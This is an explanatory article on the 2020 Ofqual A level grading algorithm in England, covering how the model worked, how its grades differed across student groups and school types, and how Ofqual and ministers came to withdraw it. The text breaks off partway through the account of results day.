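# The 2020 Ofqual grading algorithm and the decision to withdraw an automated system

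## What was the Ofqual algorithm, and what happened to it?

The Ofqual algorithm was a statistical model used to grade students in England in the summer of 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic had stopped them from sitting their exams. Ofqual, the independent regulator of qualifications and exams in England, designed it. Students received A level grades from the model on Thursday 13 August 2020. On Monday 17 August, Ofqual and the government withdrew it, and nearly all students instead got the grades their schools had estimated. Writers on algorithms and AI have since cited the case as a precedent for withdrawing an automated system when its results affect groups unequally.

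### Exams, grades and university places

Students in England usually take GCSEs in a range of subjects at 16. Many then take A levels at 18, most often in three subjects. A level grades run from A* down to E, with U for a fail. Four exam boards (AQA, OCR, Pearson and WJEC) set and mark the papers. Ofqual regulates the boards and has a statutory duty to maintain standards, so a B in one year should represent the same quality of work as a B in another.

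A levels carry high stakes because universities use them to choose students. Students apply before their exams, using their teachers' predicted grades, and a university that wants them usually makes an offer conditional on their results. *How do unis make their decisions?*, from the UK's admissions service, UCAS, gives the example of AAB with the A in chemistry. A student with that offer who gets a B in chemistry has missed the condition, and the university may give the place to someone else. Results come out in August for courses that start in the autumn, so there is little time to correct a wrong grade.

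In a normal year, a student's grade comes from their own exam papers. The regulator's guide for teachers, *How GCSE and A level grading works* (2025), says that examiners mark without knowing the student's name or school, and that each usually marks one question across many scripts. Once marking is nearly complete, the exam boards decide how many marks each grade requires. They start by predicting the year's grades from earlier results. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), the technical report published with the 2020 results, the boards sort earlier students into ten bands by average GCSE grade, work out what share of each band got each A level grade, and apply those shares to the current year's students. A year group with stronger GCSEs therefore gets a higher prediction. Senior examiners then read scripts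 close to the suggested boundaries, compare them with scripts from the year before and recommend the final boundaries. *How GCSE and A level grading works* also states that no quota limits how many students can get a grade.

Statistics already played a large part in English grading before 2020. But they helped to set grade boundaries that were the same for everyone who sat the paper, and each student's own marks determined their grade. The exam boards also relied on statistical predictions only for groups of more than 500 students whose earlier results they could trace. In 2020 there were no exam marks, and Ofqual's model predicted each school's results in each subject. The prediction was given full weight when the group was larger than about 15 students.

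### From cancellation to reversal

On 18 March 2020 Gavin Williamson, then Secretary of State for Education, told Parliament that schools would close to most pupils and that the summer exams would not take place. In September, Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs in *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee* that Ofqual had advised holding the exams with social distancing because it considered this the best way to produce valid qualifications.

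On 31 March, Williamson (2020) sent Ofqual's chief regulator instructions for a substitute for exams, in *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier*. Students should get calculated results based on their schools' judgements. Ofqual was to standardise those judgements, adjusting them statistically so that a grade meant the same everywhere, and to ensure, as far as possible, that the spread of grades had "a similar profile" to earlier years. He also asked for an appeals process, limited to errors of data or procedure, and for a chance to sit a real exam later. Taylor summed up the central demand as a direction to avoid "excessive grade inflation", meaning a jump in grades that better work does not explain.

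The demand that national results look like those of 2019 mattered more than any detail of the model. Teachers' forecasts tend to be generous. In the research Ofqual reviewed, about half were right, a third were too high and a sixth were too low. Meeting the demand therefore meant that some students would get lower grades than their teachers had estimated, whichever formula was used. Few people objected to the principle at the time. Taylor reported that 89% of those who answered Ofqual's consultation agreed with its aims for standardisation.

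Schools and colleges, known as centres, sent the exam boards a centre assessment grade (CAG) and a rank for every student in every subject. The CAG was the grade the centre judged the student most likely to have achieved had the exams gone ahead. Ofqual also wanted students ranked from strongest to weakest because teachers are better at putting students in order than at forecasting their exact grades. By early June the boards had more than five million of these entries. Ofqual had told centres not to reveal them to students or parents, so that teachers could judge without pressure. CAGs were separate from the predicted grades on university applications and could differ from them.

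The boards then ran Ofqual's model, which predicted each centre's spread of grades in a subject, largely from its past results. The model assigned these calculated grades to students in rank order. Under the small-cohort rule, the CAGs counted for more, or determined the grades alone, where a centre had few students in a subject.

A level students got their calculated grades on 13 August. Four days later, after a public outcry, Taylor announced in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (2020) that each student would receive the higher of their centre assessment grade (CAG) and their calculated grade. Revised A level grades reached centres on 19 August, according to the government's guidance, *Taking exams during the coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak* (2020). GCSE results came out on 20 August under the same rule, so no GCSE student received a grade that the model had lowered. Scotland,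 Wales and Northern Ireland had built similar models and dropped them too.

### How many grades the model changed

The boards issued 718,276 A level grades to about 275,000 students. Under the model, 27.6% of these grades were A or A*, slightly more than the 25.2% in 2019 but well below the 37.7% that the teachers' estimates (CAGs) would have produced.

The model left 58.7% of grades the same as the CAG. It lowered 39.1%: 35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more. It raised only 2.2%. Ofqual stressed that 96.4% of calculated grades were the same as the CAG or within one grade of it. That figure is correct, but it includes the 35.6% that were lowered by one grade, and a one-grade drop can be enough for a student to miss a university offer.

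The number of changed grades also doesn't show how many students the model affected, because most students had more than one grade. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020), from that December, shows that the model changed every grade for 15.1% of A level students, some grades for another 55.0%, and none for 29.9%. (The accompanying text swaps the 15.1% and 29.9% figures, but the totals in the table are consistent only with the figures as given here.) Roughly 184,000 students, two in three, had at least one grade below the one their centre had submitted.

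A lowered grade was not necessarily wrong. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had estimated how a student would do on a good day, but in any real exam season some students have a bad day. Nobody can say which students would have had one in 2020, which is a large part of why the grades were so hard to defend to the people who got them.

### Terms used in the debate

The Ofqual model belongs to a wider class of systems, and a few terms help in comparing it with others.

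| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automated decision system | Software that makes decisions about people or largely determines them | A program that sets students' grades from their school's past results |
| Developer | The organisation that builds a model or decision system and supplies it (EU law says "provider") | Ofqual, which designed the grading model |
| Deployer | The organisation that uses a system on people, whether or not it built it | The exam boards, which ran the model and issued the grades |
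| Withdrawal | Ending the use of a deployed system, with or without cancelling its past decisions | The announcement of 17 August 2020 |
| Restriction | Keeping a system running but limiting its functions, users or purposes | A bank lets a credit model approve loans but no longer refuse them |
| Rollback | Replacing a new version of a system with the previous one | A company restores last month's chatbot after a faulty update |
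| Fallback | Whatever makes the decisions once the system is withdrawn | The CAGs |

Developer and deployer were less separate here than the table suggests. In his letter, Williamson told Ofqual to mandate the method of calculation, so the boards had no freedom to reject the model. Ofqual also couldn't roll back to the previous system, because the model had replaced exams and nobody could hold those in August. It did have CAGs to fall back on, because the model had needed one for almost every student as an input. Without those grades already on file, a reversal within four days would hardly have been possible.

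Disparity and bias are often confused. A disparity is a difference in outcomes or error rates between groups, whatever its cause. In 2019, with ordinary exams, 28.3% of A level grades in the South East were A or above, compared with 21.0% in the East Midlands. This disparity alone is not evidence of unfair marking, because students in the two regions may have differed in what they knew. A system is biased if it gives members of one group worse results than equally able members of another. Proving bias requires an independent measure of ability, and the obvious one, the exam, did not exist for 2020.

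Unlawful discrimination is a legal conclusion. Britain's Equality Act 2010 protects listed characteristics, including sex, race and disability, and an operator can sometimes justify a rule that disadvantages one of these groups. Poverty is not listed, so a grading system could treat poorer students worse, and deserve criticism for it, without breaching the Act on that ground. A disparity is *unexplained* when the operator cannot yet state its cause and support the explanation with evidence.

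### An algorithm without machine learning

The government's announcement of the reversal, *GCSE and A level students to receive centre assessment grades*, called the grading model "the algorithm", which became its common name. The term is accurate, but it can mislead readers who now associate it with AI. Ofqual's staff and advisers wrote the model's steps themselves, and Ofqual published the formulas on results day. The model used past results as percentages, and a person with the same data could have done the calculations on a spreadsheet. In machine learning, by contrast, a computer adjusts a model's internal numbers until the model fits a set of examples, and the result may be too complex for anyone to follow. Ofqual said that one reason it chose its model over the others it had tested was that it was easy to explain to schools.

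The case still comes up in arguments about AI because the main complaint against it does not depend on the technique. The model based students' grades partly on the results of older students at the same school. It also applied one set of rules to a whole country at once, so a weakness in the design affected every exam centre where the same conditions held. A lender or an employer that scores people with a neural network can face the same complaint. Taylor came to think that improving the formula would not have helped much. The problem, according to the written statement, was a process that gave students no chance to affect their results by showing what they could do.

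The rules for the 2020 grades were public and students rejected the grades anyway, so the problem was not secrecy about the formula on results day. The comparison with AI is weak on this point, because critics of machine learning often object that nobody can trace how a system reached its decision.

Taylor told MPs that Ofqual had known in advance that the model would give private schools an advantage, because it could not standardise very small classes, and had found no way to remove that advantage. At least one of the disparities in the results therefore had a known cause, although people who treat the reversal as a precedent for withdrawing unfair systems tend to say the disparities were unexplained.

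The second claim is that these disparities were the reason for the withdrawal. On 17 August the government blamed "inconsistent and unfair outcomes" and anomalies that Ofqual had not anticipated, while Taylor spoke of anguish, damaged public confidence and the burden of appeals on teachers. "Unfair outcomes" could include a gap between rich and poor students or between private and state schools, but neither the government nor Taylor mentioned one in these statements.

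## Did the grades disadvantage poorer and minority students, and can the pattern be explained?

Whether poorer students lost out in August 2020 depends on the comparison. They lost slightly more than richer students at most grades relative to the grades their teachers had submitted, but they did about as well as usual when compared with the results of 2018 and 2019. Neither comparison settles the question, because nobody can know how they would have done in the exams they never sat.

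Both available comparisons have a weakness. The teachers' estimates (CAGs) were too generous overall to be treated as correct. Earlier exam results contain long-standing gaps between groups, and Ofqual took those gaps as its baseline, aiming for standardisation neither to widen nor to narrow them. A model that exactly reproduced the 2019 results would meet that aim, but it would also reproduce any unfairness in those results.

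### Students from richer and poorer areas

The main evidence on poverty is Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020), which it published on results day to answer questions about the two sets of grades. Ofqual sorted the A level students it could classify into three equal groups, using an official index of child poverty in their home neighbourhoods. The "poorest third" below is the group from the poorest neighbourhoods, and it includes students from well-off families who live there.

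| Share of entries | Group | 2019 exams | CAGs | Calculated grades | Drop from CAGs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or above | Poorest third | 20.0% | 31.4% | 21.0% | 10.4 points |
| A or above | Richest third | 27.6% | 39.7% | 28.3% | 11.4 points |
| C or above | Poorest third | 72.6% | 85.0% | 74.6% | 10.4 points |
| C or above | Richest third | 80.3% | 89.3% | 81.0% | 8.3 points |

The education press drew opposite headlines from these figures. Schools Week's *A level results 2020 poorer pupils see greater drop in calculated grades* (2020) led on the losses at grade C, while the headline of Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020) reported Ofqual's view that there was no bias. The figures support the first headline and do not contradict the second. In 2019 the richest third were 7.6 points ahead at grade C or above. That lead would have fallen to 4.3 points under the CAGs, and it fell to 6.4 under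 the model. Poorer students lost some of the gain their teachers' grades would have given them, but they still ended up closer to richer students than in 2019.

At grade A the effect was the opposite. The CAGs would have widened the gap from 7.6 points to 8.4, and the model reduced it to 7.3. Ofqual pointed out that richer students had the larger drop at A and A*, which is true in percentage points. But the poorest third, whose teachers had given them fewer grades at A or above, lost 33% of those grades, compared with 29% for the richest third.

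Ofqual gave two reasons why poorer students' CAGs might have been lowered more than other students'. One was research showing that teachers overestimate disadvantaged students' grades by a larger margin. The other was a ceiling effect, in which teachers have less room to be generous to a group that already gets mostly good grades.

Ofqual's table allows a rough check if we assume that the students of 2020 would have done exactly as well as those of 2019. On that assumption, 27.4% of entries from the poorest third and 19.7% from the richest third would have fallen below a C, and the CAGs lifted 45% and 46% of those, respectively, to a C or better. Teachers were about equally generous to both groups at that boundary, so the ceiling effect is enough to explain the difference. Of the entries that would have fallen below an A, the CAGs lifted 14% in the poorest third and 17% in the richest to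 an A or better, which suggests that teachers were, if anything, more generous to richer students at that grade.

The 2020 figures give little support to the more contentious part of Ofqual's case, the claim that teachers over-predicted grades more for poorer students. The research is also less one-sided than the annex implies. In its main technical report, Ofqual cited the same literature review for a different finding, that teachers may under-predict the grades of high-attaining disadvantaged students.

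Eligibility for free school meals is a narrower measure of poverty because it depends on the family's own circumstances. Eligible students made up about 5% of the A level entries that Ofqual analysed. Their share of grades at A or above fell from 18.1% in 2019 to 18.0% in 2020, while the share for students known not to be eligible rose from 24.2% to 25.1%. The gap grew from 6.1 to 7.1 percentage points, slightly more than the 6.8 points of 2018. The eligible students of 2020 had somewhat weaker GCSEs than those of 2019, so part of the change was to be expected. The gap at grade C or above hardly changed.

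### Independent schools and sixth form colleges

Differences between types of school were much larger. The table shows the share of A level grades at A or above in centres that had entries in all three years, and the change at C or above for comparison.

| Type of centre | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | Change since 2019, A or above | Change since 2019, C or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent schools | 45.8% | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 | +2.3 |
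| Comprehensives | 21.3% | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 | +2.5 |
| Academies | 24.9% | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 | +1.9 |
| Selective state schools | 37.5% | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 | +0.2 |
| Sixth form, further education and tertiary colleges | 21.6% | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Other | 23.6% | 24.4% | 28.0% | +3.6 | +5.0 |

The share of top grades at independent schools rose by 4.7 percentage points, more than twice the rise at comprehensives. At C or above, however, comprehensives improved slightly more. Relative to their starting shares, both types of school increased their top grades by about a tenth, while the colleges' top grades rose by less than a fiftieth and stayed below their 2018 level.

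Ofqual wrote that this variation between types of centre reflected what happens in a typical year, but its own table makes that hard to accept. Excluding the mixed "other" group, the changes from 2018 to 2019 were all within 0.8 points of one another, while those from 2019 to 2020 ranged over 4.4 points.

The likely cause is class size, because the small-cohort rule gave full or partial weight to teachers' optimistic grades in small classes. The results by subject fit this explanation closely. In Latin, 72% of centres had a small cohort, and the share of students with an A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the statistical prediction. In music, the figures were 69% and 17.5 points. In mathematics, 9% of centres had a small cohort, and the share was 0.4 points higher than predicted.

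According to figures attributed to the sixth form colleges, the algorithm alone graded 78% of their entries, against 28% at independent schools. This is plausible, given how large many college classes are, but it remains unconfirmed because Ofqual's tables on small cohorts are broken down by subject, not by type of centre. For the same reason, the tables do not show how much of the 4.7-point rise came from small classes and how much from other causes, such as a stronger year group.

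The tables on poverty could easily have hidden this split. Ofqual took students' backgrounds from the National Pupil Database, a government record of school pupils, and had no match for about 16% of the entries it analysed. According to *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (Noden, Rutherford and colleagues, 2021), a later study for Ofqual, background data were missing for more than 40% of students at independent schools and more than 40% at sixth form colleges, the types of centre at opposite ends of the table above. Many of the students who gained most and many of those who gained least therefore ended up together in a "not known" category, whose share of top grades rose by only 0.6 points.

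### What the equality analyses tested

As well as using simple averages, Ofqual's analysts ran a regression for the technical report. This method estimates how strongly each characteristic is associated with higher or lower grades among otherwise similar students. They controlled for GCSE results, gender, ethnicity, first language, special educational needs, free school meals, neighbourhood poverty and subject, and allowed for differences between individual centres. They then checked whether the effect of each characteristic had changed in 2020.

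Most changes were very small. Students from the poorest third of neighbourhoods were 0.05 of a grade behind comparable students from the middle third in 2019, and 0.02 behind in 2020. The gap for students eligible for free school meals widened from 0.04 of a grade to 0.08, the same as in 2018. The only change Ofqual counted as important was that boys lost the lead of 0.11 of a grade they had held over comparable girls in 2019. That lead had already shrunk between 2018 and 2019, so Ofqual regarded its disappearance as the continuation of a trend.

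Ofqual counted a change as important only if it reached a tenth of a standard deviation, or roughly 0.12 of a grade. It called this threshold highly cautious, which it is by the usual standards of education research. Students who had special educational needs but no formal statement of them had a relative loss of 0.09 of a grade, which is just below the threshold but still amounts to one grade in every eleven entries. Their share of grades at A or above fell from 23.4% to 22.0%, while the share for students without special needs rose.

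The regression also covered less than its conclusion suggests. Because computing power was limited, Ofqual included only the ten most popular subjects in the dataset, which made up 78% of the entries. Small classes are rare in most of these subjects. The dataset already excluded mathematics, the largest A level, because its new specification was too recent for a three-year comparison. Ofqual analysed mathematics separately and found no sign of bias there either. The regression did not include school type as a variable, so it was not designed to show whether independent schools had gained at the expense of colleges.

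Ofqual made the closest comparison with real exams before the results came out, by running the model on 2019 data and checking its predictions against the grades students had earned. In five GCSE and three A level subjects, it then tested whether the errors were related to the make-up of each centre, including the proportions of girls, poorer students, students with special needs and non-white students. Ofqual concluded that the model did not itself introduce bias, but acknowledged that it had not tested the whole process, because the test left out the teachers' rank orders. If a teacher ranked a student too low because of prejudice, the model would pass the error on.

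A fuller analysis by Lee, Stringer and Zanini followed in December 2020. It compared all three sets of grades (CAGs, calculated grades and the final grades that replaced them) with exam results from 2018 and 2019, for both GCSEs and A levels. Ofqual's press notice, *Summer 2020 outcomes did not systemically disadvantage students* (2020), gives the broad conclusion in its title. The abstract, reproduced in FE News' *Student-level equalities analyses for GCSE and A level* (2020), adds that, on the simple comparisons, the calculated grades would have preserved past relationships between students' backgrounds and results more closely than either the CAGs or the final grades did.

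This is good evidence that the model did not make gaps between rich and poor students much wider than before, but it is no evidence that the earlier gaps were fair. Noden and colleagues used the same dataset, so the problem of missing data remains.

### Ethnicity

Claims about race and the 2020 grades often combine two separate questions: whether minority students did worse than in earlier years, and whether the model lowered the grades their teachers submitted more often than it did for other students.

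Ofqual found little change in the gaps between ethnic groups. The share of Black students' grades at A or above rose from 16.4% in 2019 to 17.7% in 2020, and the share for white students rose from 24.7% to 25.5%, so the gap narrowed by about half a percentage point. At C or above, the gap between the two groups widened by 0.2 points. Asian students stayed 3.5 points behind white students at A or above, and Chinese students remained far ahead of every other group.

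The regression results are slightly less reassuring. Among otherwise comparable students, Black students were 0.09 of a grade behind white students in both 2018 and 2019, and 0.14 behind in 2020. For Asian students, the gap grew from 0.04 to 0.07. The increase of 0.05 for Black students is equivalent to losing one more grade in every twenty entries, which is well below Ofqual's threshold. Both increases would be statistically significant by conventional tests, but Ofqual doubted that such tests were useful on datasets this large.

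Noden and colleagues added up how many grades each A level student's calculated results fell short of their CAGs across all subjects. Overall, 10.3% of students had a shortfall of three grades or more. The figure was 10.0% for white students, 12.9% for Asian students and 13.1% for Black students. It was also higher in the poorest fifth of neighbourhoods (11.6%) than in the richest fifth (9.8%).

They then looked for the source of these differences among 82,830 students who had taken three A levels, all in classes of more than 15. When the analysis included only personal characteristics and GCSE results, the odds of a three-grade shortfall were 20% higher for Black students than for white students. Adjusting for each student's centre reduced the difference to 4%, too small to distinguish from chance, and adjusting for subjects as well removed it. After both adjustments, the odds for Asian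 students were still 10% higher than for white students. At a typical centre, the probability of a three-grade shortfall was about 17% for an Asian girl and 15.7% for a white girl.

Noden and colleagues inferred that Black students were more likely to attend centres where the model lowered everybody's grades further. In its press notice for *Grading gaps in summer 2020* (2021), Ofqual announced that poorer students had been treated fairly, which is a stronger claim than the study's analysis can support. The model worked on whole centres, so any harm it did to a group would come mainly through the centres that group attended. An analysis that compares students within the same centre excludes most of that harm. It can rule out that the model singled out Black students within a school, which the model had no means of doing because it contained no data on ethnicity, but it cannot show that Black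 students as a whole fared equally well.

If a centre's students all lost several grades, the model may have underrated the centre or its teachers may have been very generous, so a large shortfall does not prove an injustice.

The claim that the model hit schools with many minority students hardest is therefore only partly supported. For Black students, the evidence suggests a difference between centres of roughly 3 percentage points (10.0% compared with 13.1%). But neither this study nor the trial on 2019 data tested the claim directly by grouping centres by ethnic make-up and comparing how far the model had lowered their grades in 2020.

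### Strong students at historically weak centres

The cases that did most to discredit the model involved students who were far stronger than their school's past results, and these cases hardly show up in any of these averages. If no one at a school had recently earned an A* in chemistry, the model was unlikely to predict one for 2020, however good the best student was.

Ofqual at first put such cases at about 0.2%. The model also lowered about 0.2% of grades by three grades or more, but the two groups are different, because a brilliant student at a weak school might lose only one grade, from A* to A.

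Ofqual's later study of outliers, *Standardisation of grades in general qualifications in summer 2020*, describes how its staff had tried to find these students before the results came out. They searched for students at or near the top of their centre's rank order whose calculated grade differed from their CAG, and whose GCSE results or CAG were unusual for their centre. The GCSE search flagged 0.4% of entries and the CAG search flagged 0.3%, equivalent to roughly 2,900 and 2,200 grades across all A levels. These figures are not counts of wrong grades, because the thresholds were largely arbitrary and staff who looked at individual cases often could not tell whether the model had done any harm.

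Even a better method could not have determined from the available data what grade each student would have earned in the exam. A student with outstanding GCSEs might be ranked first in chemistry and get an A from the model after teachers submitted an A*. That student might have earned the A* in the exam, or had an ordinary day and earned an A. The GCSEs, rank, CAG and school's record are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only this information can distinguish between them. Knowing whether the school's other CAGs were generous helps a little, but it only changes the probability of each outcome.

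Grading each student from their own GCSEs would not have solved the problem. The correlation between GCSE results and A level grades is between 0.57 and 0.71, so GCSEs account for only a third to a half of the variation. It would also have overridden teachers' rankings, which Ofqual considered the best evidence it had. Ofqual decided to leave these students to an appeals process after the results.

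The equality analyses missed these students because there were too few of them to change the averages much. If the model had wrongly lowered all of the 0.4% of entries by one grade, the national average would have fallen by 0.004 of a grade. Even if all those students had come from the poorest third of neighbourhoods, that group's average would have fallen by less than 0.02 of a grade, below Ofqual's threshold of about 0.12 for an important change.

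Ofqual checked a related group, students with high GCSE results from poor neighbourhoods. Their share of grades at A or above rose by 3.8 points, almost exactly as much as for high attainers from rich neighbourhoods. But many able students from poor areas attend schools where high attainers are common, and the model was not especially prone to misgrade them. The check therefore doesn't show how the model treated able students who were unusual at their schools.

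There is also some evidence that the model was less reliable at weaker schools in general. In the trial on 2019 data, its predictions for A level biology were less accurate at centres with worse past results, though its accuracy in GCSE English language stayed fairly constant. Ofqual replied that the biology errors were not consistently too high or too low, so weaker centres as a group neither gained nor lost. Even if the errors balanced out across those centres, a biology student at one of them still ran a greater risk of getting the wrong grade.

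Exam results can also differ widely from teachers' estimates. In Dhillon's 2005 comparison of about 61,000 teacher estimates with A level results, which Ofqual reproduced in the outlier study, 8.8% of students finished two or more grades away from the estimate. The 2020 model moved about 3.5% of grades that far. Ofqual came to see that the smaller number caused more anger because, in an ordinary year, the surprise comes from something the student wrote.

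### Which disparities were unexplained?

As Taylor told MPs, Ofqual knew the cause of the independent schools' advantage before results day. It had considered lowering grades further at large centres to offset the generous grades at small ones, but rejected the idea because students in large classes would have received lower grades as a result of other students' optimistic teachers. Letting national results rise spared those students the further reduction but left them at a disadvantage relative to students at small centres. Ofqual had simulated the effect and, assuming that teachers over-predicted 30% of grades, expected the share at A or above to rise by about 0.9 percentage points. The actual rise was 2.4 points, partly because of other decisions in students' favour. Ofqual therefore knew the direction of the effect in advance but not its size, and the technical report gave no breakdown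 by type of centre. Ofqual also knew that the model would grade exceptional students at weak centres inaccurately, but it could not identify those students.

On results day, Ofqual published possible explanations for the gap between richer and poorer students alongside the figures, but it had not tested them. The figures are consistent with a ceiling effect, but not with greater over-prediction of poorer students' grades. Large drops were more common among Black students, and this went unexplained until 2021, when Noden and colleagues traced most of the difference to the centres those students attended.

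Why centres differed so much remains in dispute. In the same study, differences between centres accounted for more than 30% of the variation in the risk of a three-grade shortfall, while students' own characteristics accounted for about 1%. Ofqual's *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* treated the influence of centres and subjects on teachers' grades as a question the equality analyses had left open. An answer would show which centres had been generous compared with earlier years, but not which had been wrong, because a school that submitted unusually high grades may have had an unusually good year.

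## Who decided to withdraw the model, and on what grounds?

Ofqual's board decided to withdraw the model on Sunday 16 August 2020, the day before the public announcement. It gave the loss of public confidence as its reason and did not find that the grades were biased. Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, had argued that afternoon for keeping the calculated grades and letting students appeal based on their mock exams. The board thought such appeals would be unfair, might be impossible to run in time and would no longer satisfy the public.

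*Witness Statement provided by Sir Ian Bauckham* (Bauckham, 2025) is the most detailed account of the decision given to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the public inquiry into the handling of the pandemic. Bauckham, who became Ofqual's chief regulator in 2025, was on its board in 2020 but missed the meeting on 15 August. He worked largely from minutes and emails, but his account is still Ofqual's version of its own conduct. The ministers' side is less well documented. Williamson (2025) explained in *Third Witness Statement of Sir Gavin Williamson CBE* that he often deleted texts and WhatsApp messages and had none left from the period. The Inquiry had apparently not published its report on children and young people by early December 2026, so nobody independent has yet ruled on where the accounts differ.

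### Two duties and a limited power

Ofqual is a government department that has no minister in charge and answers directly to Parliament. The Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act 2009 sets its objectives, two of which conflicted in August 2020. The standards objective requires Ofqual to make sure that a grade reliably indicates what a student knows and can do, and that it represents the same level of attainment from year to year. The public confidence objective requires Ofqual to promote public confidence in qualifications.

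Bauckham explains that the two objectives usually support each other, because people would stop trusting an A that had become easier to get. But keeping the standard sometimes produces results that the public dislikes. Bauckham writes that Ofqual's role in such cases is to explain the results and why standards matter. By that reasoning, Ofqual should have kept defending the model, as it did until the last weekend.

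In 2020 no set of grades could meet both objectives. The teachers' estimates (CAGs) would have caused steep grade inflation. The calculated grades avoided most of it, but only by overruling teachers' judgements of individual students, who had sat no exam that could explain the difference.

Williamson could influence the choice but could not dictate it. According to *Corporate Statement of Jenny Oldroyd on behalf of the Department for Education* (2025), the education secretary may publish a direction setting out government policy, and Ofqual must then "have regard" to it. Ofqual had to weigh the policy seriously but could still conclude that its own objectives mattered more. Ministers rarely use the power, but Williamson used it several times during the pandemic.

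### Warnings from March to early August

According to Oldroyd, officials told Williamson on 16 March, before the government had cancelled the exams, that moderating teachers' estimates would probably lower them overall and might provoke many challenges. A paper for ministers at the end of April listed further risks, including lawsuits over the method, widespread dissatisfaction, and real or perceived disadvantage to some groups. The paper concluded that together these could damage public confidence in qualifications.

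In June, Tim Leunig, an economic adviser to the Chancellor and a member of Ofqual's expert advisory group, warned that the model would lower many students' grades. He also thought it might favour grammar and private schools.

Sir Jon Coles, chief executive of the schools group United Learning, wrote to Williamson directly to object. He said that where a school entered many students for a subject, the model would discard the teachers' grades and rely entirely on a statistical prediction and the rank order. Ofqual accepted that its predictions were unreliable for small groups. Coles argued that they were also unreliable for large ones, because a school's results vary so much from year to year that a forecast would be accurate only in a minority of cases. He agreed that somebody had to moderate the teachers' grades, but he did not accept that this method was fair to individuals.

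According to Tes, Coles told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that Williamson had replied that Coles might be right but it was too late to do anything. In his own oral evidence (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2025), Williamson did not recall saying this. He said that he had understood the argument, that Ofqual had assured him its system was the right one, and that Coles's concerns should have led to a change.

Meanwhile his officials were looking for ways to answer Coles. On 20 July Michelle Meadows, Ofqual's executive director for research, sent them a rebuttal of Coles's alternative model. She argued that the model treated high CAGs as a sign that a school had improved, when they might only show that its teachers had been generous. Schools that had used their past results to keep their estimates realistic would then lose out to schools that had not. Her criticism was fair, but it did not make Ofqual's own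 predictions any more accurate for individual students.

Other critics wanted to see the model before it graded anyone. Parliament's Education Committee warned in July that the system might disadvantage poorer and minority students, and called on Ofqual to publish the details immediately. Ofqual published an outline on 21 July but held back the formulas until results day. It feared that some schools would work out their students' grades early, and that a few that had not finished submitting their estimates might manipulate them.

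The Royal Statistical Society objected to the confidentiality agreement that Ofqual required outside experts to sign. After the withdrawal, Ofqual replied that the agreement covered only private discussions and data, and that experts could still comment on the model in public. The society answered that the agreement would have prevented it from discussing how Ofqual chose the model and settled its trade-offs. The Office for Statistics Regulation, which reviewed the case after the society complained, accepted that some secrecy was necessary but thought that more openness and outside challenge might have helped.

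The exam boards raised their own concerns on 23 July, when they saw how far the small-cohort rule was pushing up results in some subjects. One suggestion was to accept the CAGs for every A level. Ofqual refused, partly because it had to settle the data for universities by the next day. It also argued that this would undermine public confidence, though three weeks later it used the CAGs in order to support public confidence. The boards' joint council asked Ofqual to consider more research on how the rule affected different types of school, and wanted the minister and Ofqual's board to know about the problem.

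Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, had begun to worry about exceptional students at weak schools. On 30 July, two weeks before results day, he asked whether the model had a "flattening effect" on them. Meadows replied that nobody had done that analysis. Cambridge Assessment, the parent of the exam board OCR, had estimated that the model might treat between 400 and 4,000 of OCR's candidates unfairly, though nobody had agreed on what "unfairly" meant. Taylor and Sally Collier, then chief regulator, discussed the estimate on 31 July.

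When the board met in early August, it was seriously concerned about these outliers but reluctantly accepted that it had no valid way to correct their grades in time. It decided to let schools appeal if their 2020 students differed substantially from earlier year groups. Ofqual was then relying on an untested appeals system to correct the model's worst individual errors.

At least one board member had already considered a reversal. In early July, Bauckham pointed out to Taylor that the board could undo what it had agreed if the model's results proved "untenable".

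### Scotland's reversal and the "triple lock"

Scotland had published its results on 4 August, and its government was being heavily criticised over how a similar model had affected poorer students. Downing Street apparently asked Ofqual for the equivalent English figures later that week. On Monday 10 August, three days before English students got their results, Ofqual sent the education department data showing that the model had lowered a larger share of grades for students from poorer areas.

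Two days later Ofqual and the department were debating whether to release the socio-economic figures, in emails headed "Publish SES data (or not)". According to Bauckham, the department was concerned about reputation and Downing Street wanted a favourable comparison with Scotland. Ofqual published the figures on results day as *Annex Q*. In Bauckham's summary, the participants discuss how to present the disparity, and nobody suggests delaying the grades because of it.

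Scotland changed course on Tuesday 11 August and gave its students their teachers' grades. Taylor had already heard that morning that Williamson and Downing Street were considering the same for England. He thought this would probably contradict Ofqual's statutory objectives. Ministers then turned to the idea of letting students replace a calculated grade with a better result from a mock exam, a practice paper that many schools set during the year.

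Ofqual objected at once. Schools ran and marked mocks in different ways, some teachers marked harshly to motivate students, and some students had not revised. People who had studied outside a school had no mock results. A mock could also overturn the teachers' rank order, or give a student a higher grade than the school had thought likely after considering all the evidence, which usually included that mock.

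As an alternative, the board suggested that Ofqual could step aside and the government could issue CAGs as unregulated qualifications, so that universities and employers would know what they were. Collier agreed to put this to Williamson, who did not adopt it.

That evening the department sent Ofqual a press statement announcing a "triple lock". A student could accept the calculated grade, appeal for a mock result or sit an exam in the autumn. Ofqual pointed out that it had neither consulted on nor agreed to the plan, but the department published the statement anyway. Ofqual's board decided to try to make the policy work, mainly because it thought another ground of appeal would be better than awarding CAGs to everyone.

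Mike Cresswell, the board member who chaired Ofqual's expert advisory group, dissented in writing the next day. He argued that mocks were as inconsistent as CAGs and that better-resourced schools and parents would make the most use of the appeals. Taylor largely shared these concerns. In an email to Leunig, he complained that Ofqual had retreated from "a valid and fair algorithm" to a less valid approach because the public would not accept an algorithm. Williamson also still supported the model. In a letter to Taylor on 12 August, he described calculated grades as the fairest method available without exams.

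### Results day and the board's three options

By the afternoon of Thursday 13 August, many headteachers had complained to Ofqual about their students' results. Sixth form colleges were shocked by their grades, and students were upset that nothing they did could affect the outcome. But most of the organisations Ofqual dealt with still opposed a general switch to centre assessment grades.

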